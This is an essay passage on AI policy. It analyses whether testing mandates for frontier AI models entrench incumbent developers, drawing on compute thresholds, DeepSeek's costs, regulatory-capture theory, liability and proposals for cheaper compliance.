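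Critics accuse DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues thought some of its data seemed to come from those models, which would break OpenAI's terms of service. DeepSeek answered in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI. It conceded that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from deliberate copying.

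Customers may not care much whether a model's developer discovered its methods or copied them. A cheap model that does the same job puts pressure on the leader's price either way. Leaders can also learn from challengers, and Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy DeepSeek's technical improvements almost immediately.

Distillation matters more for the claim that newcomers can overtake the leaders. A company that relies on a rival's outputs has to wait until the rival's model is available, so it will tend to stay behind. The leader can also try to stop distillation, for example by checking who its customers are. If such followers are the main newcomers, the market has price competition but little competition to develop the next frontier model. Critics who worry about a few companies controlling the most advanced AI could accept everything in the table above and still be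 worried.

Distillation also means that a testing mandate on a leader can delay its followers. Suppose a four-week test delays a leader's release, and a follower learns from the released model. The follower then starts four weeks later too, so the gap between their releases stays the same even if the law exempts the follower. If the follower has to wait another four weeks for its own tests, the gap grows by four weeks.

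### Rich parents and patient investors

Each of these newcomers had funding that most startups can't get. High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, two years before it spun off DeepSeek. It financed DeepSeek itself because outside investors had little interest in a lab without a business model. Chinese state-linked funds invested in Zhipu before it went public.

The critics' typical example is a company that runs out of money during a four-week wait. DeepSeek has a hedge fund behind it, so its success can't show that a poorer newcomer would survive the same rules.

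But the critics then have to say who the poorer newcomer is. If everyone who gets near the frontier has hundreds of millions of dollars, there may be no company there that a $5 million testing bill would ruin, because the cost of chips keeps such companies out long before any law does. The critics could answer that cheaper training will soon let them in. V3's published cost of $5.6 million doesn't show that this has happened, because DeepSeek needed so much else before it could spend that money well.

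### What evidence would settle it

A useful study would compare entry before and after each law, in places or groups of companies that the law covers and in others that it doesn't. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

Suppose that investors funded 10 frontier ventures a year in each of two groups before a law that covered only one of them. Afterwards, they funded 12 a year in the covered group and 16 in the uncovered one. Funding rose by 2 ventures a year in the covered group and by 6 in the other, so the law's estimated effect is 2 − 6, or four fewer ventures a year. Mistral's funding round alone can't show whether a law reduced investment, because that requires a comparison with ventures the law didn't cover.

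A group that the law doesn't cover is hard to find. The EU's duties depend on where a company offers its model, and a serious developer wants European customers wherever it is based. Comparing companies just above and just below a threshold might work better, since a $480 million developer and a $520 million one should otherwise be alike, but there are very few of either.

The biggest obstacle to measuring a law's effect on entry is that few companies enter. Suppose four companies a year would enter without the law and three with it, each independently of the others. Comparing *n* years before the law with *n* years after it, the expected difference is *n* entrants, and the typical random error is √(7*n*). The difference is twice the error when *n* is 28, so researchers would need 28 years of data on each side of the law to detect that it had kept out a quarter of all entrants.

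Researchers would learn more from outcomes that vary within each company, such as the size of funding rounds, the time between the end of training and release, and newcomers' actual spending on compliance. If many developers stopped just short of 10^26 FLOP or $500 million of revenue, that would be direct evidence that the duties matter to them. Investors react when a law looks likely to pass, so a study that used only the law's effective date could miss much of the response.

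As of late November 2026, no one appears to have published such a study of frontier AI. New York's and Illinois's laws both take effect in January 2027, so researchers have about a month to record a baseline of funding rounds, planned training runs and release times.

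## Can a rule exempt small firms and still cover dangerous models?

The defenders' three replies are consistent if dangerous models are expensive to develop. A rule can then exempt small firms and still cover every dangerous model, and the large firms it covers can easily afford the tests. But if a small budget is enough to develop a dangerous model, as defenders imply when they cite DeepSeek, a rule limited to large firms will miss some of these models. Covering them would mean applying the rule to small firms, for which testing isn't cheap.

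Suppose legislators want testing to cost no more than 5 percent of what a model costs to develop. The illustrative $5 million programme meets that limit only for models that cost at least $100 million to develop. If a company develops a dangerous model for $40 million, either the rule exempts the model or the company spends the equivalent of 12.5 percent of the model's development cost on tests.

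Defenders can answer that a model near the frontier isn't necessarily dangerous. If serious danger begins only at today's frontier, exempting a company eight months behind does no damage yet. But that company may have a dangerous model eight months later, so the answer works only temporarily.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the compute thresholds

DeepSeek's V3 was far below the compute thresholds in the main laws. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training text. About two of the six operations process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter.

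According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The others do no computation for that token, so the formula should include only the active ones:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's pre-training compute is a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a thirtieth of the 10^26 in the American state laws. The later training stages took less than 5 percent of the chip-hours, so including them barely changes the total. A regulator who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and put V3 in the EU's top tier.

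DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as leading closed models of its time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3 is old now and probably not very dangerous. But if GPT-4o had been able to help with a serious attack, V3 might well have been able to help too, and a training-compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would not have covered it automatically.

DeepSeek's figures also show that a lower threshold would weaken the claim that testing is cheap. Pretraining V3 cost about $5.3 million in chip rental. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million, and the $5 million testing programme would add 3 percent. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $16 million, and testing would add 31 percent.

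### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln *g*

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until it needs 10^25 FLOP | Years until it needs 3.3 × 10^24 (V3's level) |
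|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, in about two years a developer could train a model with that capability on a tenth of the compute, and California's threshold would no longer cover it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold. Each reduction would also extend the rule to developers with smaller budgets. Barnett adds that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

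The rates are very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest. It studied more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95 percent interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar figure for the price of running models, which better algorithms alone cut 3.2-fold a year.

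*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one scale of capability, and its central estimate is that better methods bring a sixfold gain each year. To separate that gain from the effect of bigger training runs, the team needed to know how much extra compute improves capability, and it had enough data for only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two of the families imply gains of 4-fold or 5-fold a year, and the third implies 20-fold. The full range runs from 1, at which the threshold would never go out of date, to 50, at which it would do so in seven months.

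The sixteenfold rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley. It identifies which models from 2023 to 2025 reached each level of capability with the least compute, and includes improvements made after pretraining. The median gain across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. This kind of measurement matters most to a regulator who wants to know how soon followers can reproduce a capability, but it is also the least certain of the three.

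Algorithmic progress may not come at a smooth yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. It also finds much smaller gains for small models than for large ones. A threshold could therefore work for several years and then suddenly fail.

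In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from earlier models also fitted later ones closely, which is some evidence that these scores drift very little. In mathematics, the best scores kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with a sixteenfold gain in every skill, and they suggest that a threshold might go out of date quickly for one dangerous skill and slowly for another.

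In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. Yet the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold in about two years. A developer with a small budget can therefore match abilities that were impressive two years ago, but seldom the newest ones.

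Compute is also a rough guide to what an individual model can do. After allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. That is more than the tenfold gap between the European and American compute thresholds.

### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. Andreessen Horowitz had made the opposite objection, that the bill would cover too many developers.

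Newsom also thought the bill was too broad because it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems. He wanted the law to consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. But he did not name a dangerous small model or propose his own threshold. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

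His objection is strongest for biology. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. That is a millionth of SB 1047's threshold. At DeepSeek's price per operation, the training would cost about $160. Similar tools could one day help someone design a biological weapon, and a compute threshold low enough to include them would also cover university laboratories and students.

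Most of a $5 million testing programme would be pointless for such a model, which can't break into a computer network or escape anyone's control. Governments might do better to check orders for synthetic DNA, which would put the cost on the companies that sell it. Newsom's objection is weaker for hacking or loss of control. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

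### Testing the leaders first

Defenders can therefore accept that a rule for large firms will miss some models but argue that it still gives early warning. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better chips and algorithms. Under the "access effect", a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Under the "performance effect", developers who keep spending the same amount get better models. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and other developers reach it later.

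Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP, a follower with 10^25 and a university with 10^23, and their compute budgets stay constant. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the follower acquires a given capability 1.3 years after the leader, and the university acquires it 3.9 years after the leader. Governments could use that time to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on laboratory equipment, but only if someone has tested the leader's model and told them what it can do.

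The leders would pay for the tests, and taxpayers and the owners of vulnerable systems would pay for most of the preparation. This fits well with the replies that testing is cheap and that only large firms have to do it. But the followers' models would still be exempt. Even after tests had shown that a leader's model can write dangerous exploits, a follower could release, without safeguards, a model that does the same.

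The warning may also be short. Followers have growing budgets and can learn from the leaders' outputs, so the best open models trail the leaders by roughly four to eight months. If a leader publishes its model's parameters, or a spy steals them, others get the capability immediately. There is no warning if the leader's tests miss a capability.

More time doesn't help equally in every field. A leader can offer its better model to defenders, which might work well for finding software flaws before attackers do. In biology the attacker may have the advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The leader's advantage also shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling, because followers catch up once the leader's model can hardly improve.

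### Attaching duties to the company

A legislature could also regulate the companies most likely to make dangerous models instead of trying to identify the models themselves. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer a sample clause that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A covered company's duties could then extend to all its models, and to matters such as protecting its secrets and vetting its staff.

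Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover some small models that a compute threshold misses. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although OpenAI almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP to train it. The rule would impose duties on OpenAI for o1-mini, but not on a small company with an equally capable model.

Their approach also avoids arguments about how to count compute, such as whether to include failed training runs or the work of another model that generated training data. The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 for V3, for example, leaves out the computation behind the R1 model that helped to teach it. Accountants would still have to decide what counts as AI research, and a company might split itself up to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with these problems as they do in banking and labour law, especially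 since so few companies are involved.

They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, which would bear the cost. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, the illustrative testing programme would cost 0.5 percent of that spending. The reply that testing is cheap would therefore be true of every covered company, as long as the duties didn't grow much beyond that programme.

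But this rule might well exempt DeepSeek, the company that defenders themselves cite as proof that newcomers can approach the frontier. Spread over four years, the server and operating costs that SemiAnalysis estimated come to about $640 million a year, well below the limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit their approach could miss dangerous models behind the frontier, and they write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those. A second rule could cover such models if only a few companies made them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay small for long. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, which would move much of the cost from developers to the public.

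### Attaching duties to what a model can do

A capability threshold answers Newsom's objection most directly. If the law applied to any model that could substantially help with a biological attack, the developer's size and the amount of compute would not matter. The law would cover V3 if it had that capability and exempt a model that cost a billion dollars but lacked it.

But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it. If every developer must test, small firms pay for tests before they know whether they are exempt. The law could instead let developers decide whether to test, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a rule would give companies a perverse incentive to avoid investigating what their models can do. They also note that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them.

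A cheap first check would reduce the cost. Suppose developers release 100 new models a year that could be dangerous, and 10 of them are. A $50,000 check catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones (all invented figures). The 8 dangerous and 9 harmless models it flags then go through the full $5 million programme. The total is $90 million, compared with $500 million for fully testing all 100.

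The check would add about 1 percent to the cost of a training run like V3's. But it would miss 2 dangerous models, and the developers of 9 harmless ones would pay $5 million each to show that their models were harmless. A stricter check would miss fewer dangerous models but flag more harmless ones. A developer that wants to stay exempt could also run the check badly, since a model often looks less capable when testers put in little effort.

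Legislators could use compute as a filter to spare the smallest developers even the $50,000. Curves like those of Zhang and colleagues show roughly the best score anyone has achieved with a given amount of compute. A developer whose model is far too small to reach a worrying score could skip the check. Regulators would have to redraw the curves regularly, since the one for mathematics kept moving. The curves also describe language models on ordinary benchmarks, so regulators would need a separate way to catch a specialised biological model.

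## Do fears of capture argue for better design or for no mandate?

Thresholds and filters like these help only if a legislature chooses them well, and many critics doubt that it will. They expect the leading companies to help write the rules, because those companies know the technology best. The critics think the resulting mandate would serve those companies, so they would rather have no mandate.

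That conclusion needs more than a risk of capture. A mandate is worth having if

*B* > *C* + *H*

where *B* is the value of the harm it prevents each year, *C* is the cost of compliance and *H* is the harm to competition. Capture can lower *B* by weakening the tests, or raise *H* by loading costs onto challengers, and the mandate may still pass. Since a legislature can redesign a version that fails, the case for no mandate requires every version that could realistically become law to fail.

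Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1 percent chance each year of an AI disaster costing $100 billion, and that a testing mandate cuts the chance to 0.9 percent. The mandate then prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. If ten companies each spend $5 million a year on tests, the mandate is worthwhile as long as it does less than $50 million a year of harm to competition. If a strong new competitor would save customers $200 million a year, the mandate could lower the chance of one appearing by up to 25 percentage points before it did more harm than good.

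If lobbyists dilute the tests until they cut the chance of disaster only to 0.95 percent, the benefit falls to $50 million. That just covers compliance, so any harm to competition makes the mandate a net loss. But this doesn't show that the original mandate would also be a net loss. Nobody knows the real chance of a disaster, so people who agree about capture can still disagree about mandates.

### Stigler's theory and the two degrees of capture

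In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture. He argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a small group with a lot at stake organises better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. If a rule brings five companies $10 million each and costs 100 million customers 60 cents each, the companies gain $50 million and the public loses $60 million. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, but few customers will object over 60 cents. An industry may want regulators to keep out new competitors. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

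The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies a later version of the theory to AI in *The political economy of artificial intelligence*. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, but argues that the rules they help to pass, which it calls "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats", still raise smaller rivals' costs.

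R Street estimates that quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80 percent since 2023, and it thinks this competition gives AI companies a motive to want testing mandates. It warns that incumbents could shape the legal categories so that the burden falls on other firms, but American state laws have so far put most of the burden on the largest developers.

Stigler's theory predicts who will influence a rule, but not how bad the result will be. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that a rule does, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rule, or replacing both the rule and the agency. Only strong capture is a reason for repeal,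 and even then replacement may be the better choice.

The United States replaced its offshore drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service, after the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon platform killed eleven workers in April 2010. Federal investigators found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated. They also found falsified safety records and rubber-stamped inspections. As *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts, the Obama administration abolished the agency but kept offshore drilling regulated by dividing its work among three new ones. The agency had also failed by being too lenient, which Stigler's model of blocked entry doesn't describe well.

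### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied which kind of capture experts expect in AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so they would exclude a good rule that a company lobbied for and a bad rule that legislators wrote without industry influence.

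The study drew on 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them in the United States. Nobody contacted for the study worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Each expert saw a list of ways to influence policy and picked the ones they considered most important in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
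|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Framing the debate, for example as a race with China that regulation would lose |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research that suits the company |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to technical experts and well-known executives |
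| Media capture | 7 | Influencing policymakers through the press |

Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy was already captured. Their main fear was that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One thought developers weren't seeking such protection because their products weren't yet a commercial success, but Anthropic now earns too much for that to be a good reason. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs. A former congressional staffer gave the critics more support, suggesting that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do.

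Seventeen interviews can show that a channel of influence exists but not how much it changes the law, and these took place before any of the American frontier AI laws passed. They do show that capture needn't favor incumbents. Two experts brought up Mistral, a newcomer that may have attempted capture. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would exempt the company.

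AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* reports a larger count. In 100 articles, the lab found 249 cases that fit its 27 patterns of corporate capture. It chose articles published around the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and three international AI summits, when companies were probably lobbying hardest, so the count can't show how common capture is. A case of influence also doesn't prove that the public ended up worse off.

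In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in *AI & Society*, Thomas Metcalf argues for more caution. He believes that the field has enormous potential for capture and that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites his three reasons for concern: the technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few of those companies hold most of the resources. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, the likely harms include unjust barriers for smaller developers, and Metcalf finds the several proposed remedies he reviews insufficient or underdeveloped.

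His verdict is a reason to doubt that redesign is easy. But an insufficient remedy might still reduce strong capture to weak capture, and a weakly captured mandate is worth keeping.

### The case for having no mandate

Critics can reply that no one gets to choose from a menu of designs, because the lobbying that would distort a bad mandate also influences which mandate passes. Suppose a legislature that sets out to write one has a 30 percent chance of producing a good law, worth $100 million a year to the public after all costs. It has a 40 percent chance of producing a weakly captured law worth $20 million, and a 30 percent chance of producing a strongly captured one that costs the public $150 million. With these invented figures, the expected result in millions of dollars a year is

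0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 − 0.3 × 150 = −7

The public is better off if the legislature never starts work on a mandate, even though most of the laws it might produce would do good. This version of the argument depends on the bad laws being hard to undo. If lawmakers repealed a strongly captured mandate soon enough to limit the loss to $50 million, the expected result would be a gain of $23 million.

Legislators can also read a bill before they vote on it, so much of the risk comes from what officials do after it passes. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against the FRONTIER Act, which sets a broad standard for safeguards, than against SB 53, which leaves officials fairly little to decide.

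Dean Ball co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he expects regulators to defer to companies that know more than they do, even without corruption. Yet he observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to block their competitors in recent decades. He also worries that lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies could press a central AI regulator to hold back products that compete with them, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's output. That would be capture too, but it would burden OpenAI as well as a newcomer. This risk is a good reason not to give one agency general powers over AI, but a weaker reason to oppose a law that only requires tests for catastrophic dangers.

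Critics also expect narrow rules to grow. Ball cites the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls on advanced chips. Chinese buyers found ways around them, so within about two years the administration had moved from restricting a few products to regulating large computing clusters and the most advanced models worldwide. A testing mandate could expand for the same reason. If it exempts small developers and one of them releases a dangerous model, the obvious response is to lower the threshold.

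Governments can also narrow or repeal rules. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the worldwide framework, and California and New York both narrowed their frontier AI laws. But laws stay in force by default, as JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, notes in arguing for expiry dates. The airline board that Stigler described controlled entry for four decades before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

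### Liability and private governance

Without a mandate, developers need another reason to test. One candidate is liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes. Ball thinks American law almost certainly makes AI developers liable for some harms already, and courts can adapt it as new cases arise. Liability requires no tests in advance and no new agency that companies could capture.

However, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and $5 million of tests would prevent it. The expected damage is $10 million, so a company that could pay in full would buy the tests. A newcomer with $200 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $200,000 and it would skip the tests. Liability, like a rule that exempts small firms, therefore does little about a dangerous model from a company with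 little money.

Ball himself criticizes liability as a way to govern frontier development. Only about half of the money awarded in liability cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Juries award very different sums for similar harms, and in the 1980s this uncertainty left many businesses, including vaccine makers, unable to afford insurance. He also objects to making developers pay for what their customers do, since nobody can sue the phone company over a fraud committed by phone. An entrant worried about unpredictable regulators would have similar reasons to worry about juries.

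He proposes private governance instead. Developers could choose to join a private body, licensed and overseen by the government, that checks whether they take enough care. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Several such bodies would compete, so companies couldn't control the whole system by capturing one regulator. R Street would rely more on the market. It argues that public rules crowd out private ones, and that an organisation that vouched for unsafe models would lose credibility and then customers.

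Developers might prefer a lenient certifier, though. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that in the leading proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as a model, but before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave high ratings to many bad mortgage securities while taking fees from the issuers. The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. That is also a mandate, and a newcomer with no safety record might well pay a higher premium.

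Ball's plan needs a statute and officials to license the private bodies, so it depends on the political process he distrusts. Companies can choose whether to join a body, which limits the damage if one is captured. But a newcomer that can't afford to join would lack the protection from lawsuits that its larger rivals had bought.

Private regulation also tends to depend on public law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, give the example of FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, which Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis has proposed as a model for AI. FINRA is a poor precedent for doing without public rules because it enforces federal securities law, and a government agency supervises and approves its work.

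### Influence without a mandate

Incumbents shape voluntary standards too, so a government that passes no mandate doesn't escape their influence. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that announcements such as Anthropic's safety policy and companies' 2023 commitments to the White House essentially set the agenda for regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that identifies best practices for developing AI.

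A voluntary standard is less of a barrier than a law because a newcomer can ignore it. But big customers may insist on it, and a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may look at what other developers do. Liability could therefore hold newcomers to the incumbents' standards without any of the thresholds in the state laws.

Governments also intervene without a testing law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Both companies were incumbents, but a company with good contacts in Washington will probably do better in such talks than one without. Critics can answer that a mandate wouldn't necessarily stop these interventions, so companies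 might face both.

### Does less competition make AI safer?

Some defenders accept that a mandate may reduce competition but think it is still justified. They may even count reduced competition as a benefit. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, explain that competition can be dangerous because it can push companies to release models sooner and spend less on safety research. A government can also monitor a few developers more easily than many. On this view, a responsible company with a long lead could delay releasing its models while society works out how to handle them.

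Vipra and Korinek also explain how concentration can increase the danger. A company with monopoly profits has more money to build powerful models quickly, and its size helps it get chips and talent on better terms. If most of the economy runs on one model, an error in that model spreads across the economy. A dominant company also has more to gain from capturing its regulator, and capture would weaken the safety rules that were supposed to justify its dominance.

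So the loss of competition affects *B* as well as *H*, and nobody can be sure in which direction. The argument for fewer rivals also depends on the leader being careful, which a mandate can't guarantee by reducing competition. Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should keep the market open to challengers while holding the leaders to high safety standards, much as they regulate utilities. They wrote before DeepSeek's rise and expected the frontier to tend towards natural monopoly, which hasn't happened yet, but their recommendation doesn't depend on that forecast.

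A badly written mandate could make AI less safe. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets poorly chosen minimum requirements for the second company, the developer may put less effort into safety and rely on the second company's. In the same model, better rules improved safety and left both companies better off. The result is theoretical, but Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate companies that use general-purpose models instead of those that build them. If the EU had agreed, it would have risked the problem Laufer and colleagues describe.

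### Telling weak capture from strong

Whether a company supports a mandate is weak evidence of the kind of capture involved, since it may support a good rule for selfish reasons. How the mandate works in practice is better evidence.

| What to observe | Sign of weak capture | Sign of strong capture |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of models that passed | They find few serious dangers | They find many |
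| Companies' response to a bad result | They usually fix the model or delay it | They release it unchanged |
| Waiting times for equally risky models | Similar for all developers | Much longer for newcomers |
| Later amendments | Main duties stay with the largest developers | Duties move to smaller firms or to firms that use the models |
| Lawmakers' response to a scandal | They repair or replace the rule | They leave it alone |

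Whether a mandate is strongly captured depends on its total costs and benefits, so no single row settles the question. A mandate whose tests caught nothing would fail the net-benefit test, but the public would lose little by keeping it if its costs were close to zero. A mandate that kept out several challengers could still pass the net-benefit test if it prevented a disaster.

A high pass rate could also mean either that the models are safe or that the tests are too easy. Outside testers could find out which by checking a random sample of the models that passed. If they examined 20 and found no serious danger, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 14 percent of the models that passed were seriously dangerous. But a few leading developers might need several years to release 20 frontier models.

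As of early December 2026, nearly all the evidence concerns how lawmakers and companies change proposals. The states raised their thresholds, which spares smaller firms. The draft bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers would have overridden state rules on disclosure and testing and let companies pay their own evaluators, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. These changes make a mandate less protective without doing much to exclude challengers, so for now weakened mandates look like a more immediate danger than entrenched incumbents. Illinois's audits should later give some evidence of whether companies follow their safety plans, but not of whether the tests in those plans are any good.

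## Which design choices would limit an advantage for incumbents?

Researchers, lawyers and AI companies have proposed remedies for most of the problems that critics describe. Few are law yet, and most would reduce safety or require extra effort.

### Making compliance cheaper for small firms

The simplest remedy for a fixed cost is to make the duties grow with the company. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows the idea from banking, where the strictest rules apply to banks whose failure would threaten the financial system. He warns of "compliance moats", costs that only large laboratories can afford. He would put the heaviest duties on the laboratories whose failure would do the most damage. Small projects would face little paperwork and would get grants and free compliance tools to help with it.

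The American state laws already do this in two steps, but steps create the cliff described earlier. A sliding scale would remove it. Suppose a company had to spend 1 percent of its revenue above $500 million on testing, up to $5 million a year. It would reach that maximum only at $1 billion of revenue, and a developer that makes 10 cents on each extra dollar of sales would still keep 9 cents. However, a developer can't run just part of an uplift trial, so a regulator would have to choose which tests come first, and mid-sized developers would leave some dangers unchecked.

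In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) instead suggest delaying a duty until compliance is cheap for everybody. They predict that AI systems will take over much of the compliance work, such as running evaluations and writing reports. A law could therefore include an "automatability trigger", which brings a duty into force only once AI can do most of that work at an acceptable price.

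Their example is a law against exporting the parameters of a model that would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to wrongly clear no more than 1 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of the others. It would also have to be available to every firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model. All these figures are placeholders.

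A $10,000 test would equal about 0.2 percent of the published training cost of DeepSeek's V3, compared with about 90 percent for the illustrative $5 million programme. A trigger limits how much each covered firm pays, so it would help a firm that trains cheaply but still meets the coverage threshold.

The error rate would be hard to prove, though. To be 95 percent confident that a test misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, officials would have to run it on 299 models they knew to be dangerous and have it catch every one. Nobody has 299 such models, and building them would be reckless. The Secretary would have to accept weaker evidence, or the law might never take effect. A Secretary who disliked the law could also decline to make the finding.

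O'Keefe and Frazier concede that dangerous capabilities may arrive before cheap tools to test for them, in which case the duty would start too late. They also point out that AI can't shorten a compulsory waiting period or replace every human red-teamer. They want several vendors to compete, because a single one could charge high prices. The leading AI companies are well placed to build these tools, so without competition a newcomer might have to buy them from a rival. No legislature appears to have used a trigger of this kind.

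### Limiting delay and refusal

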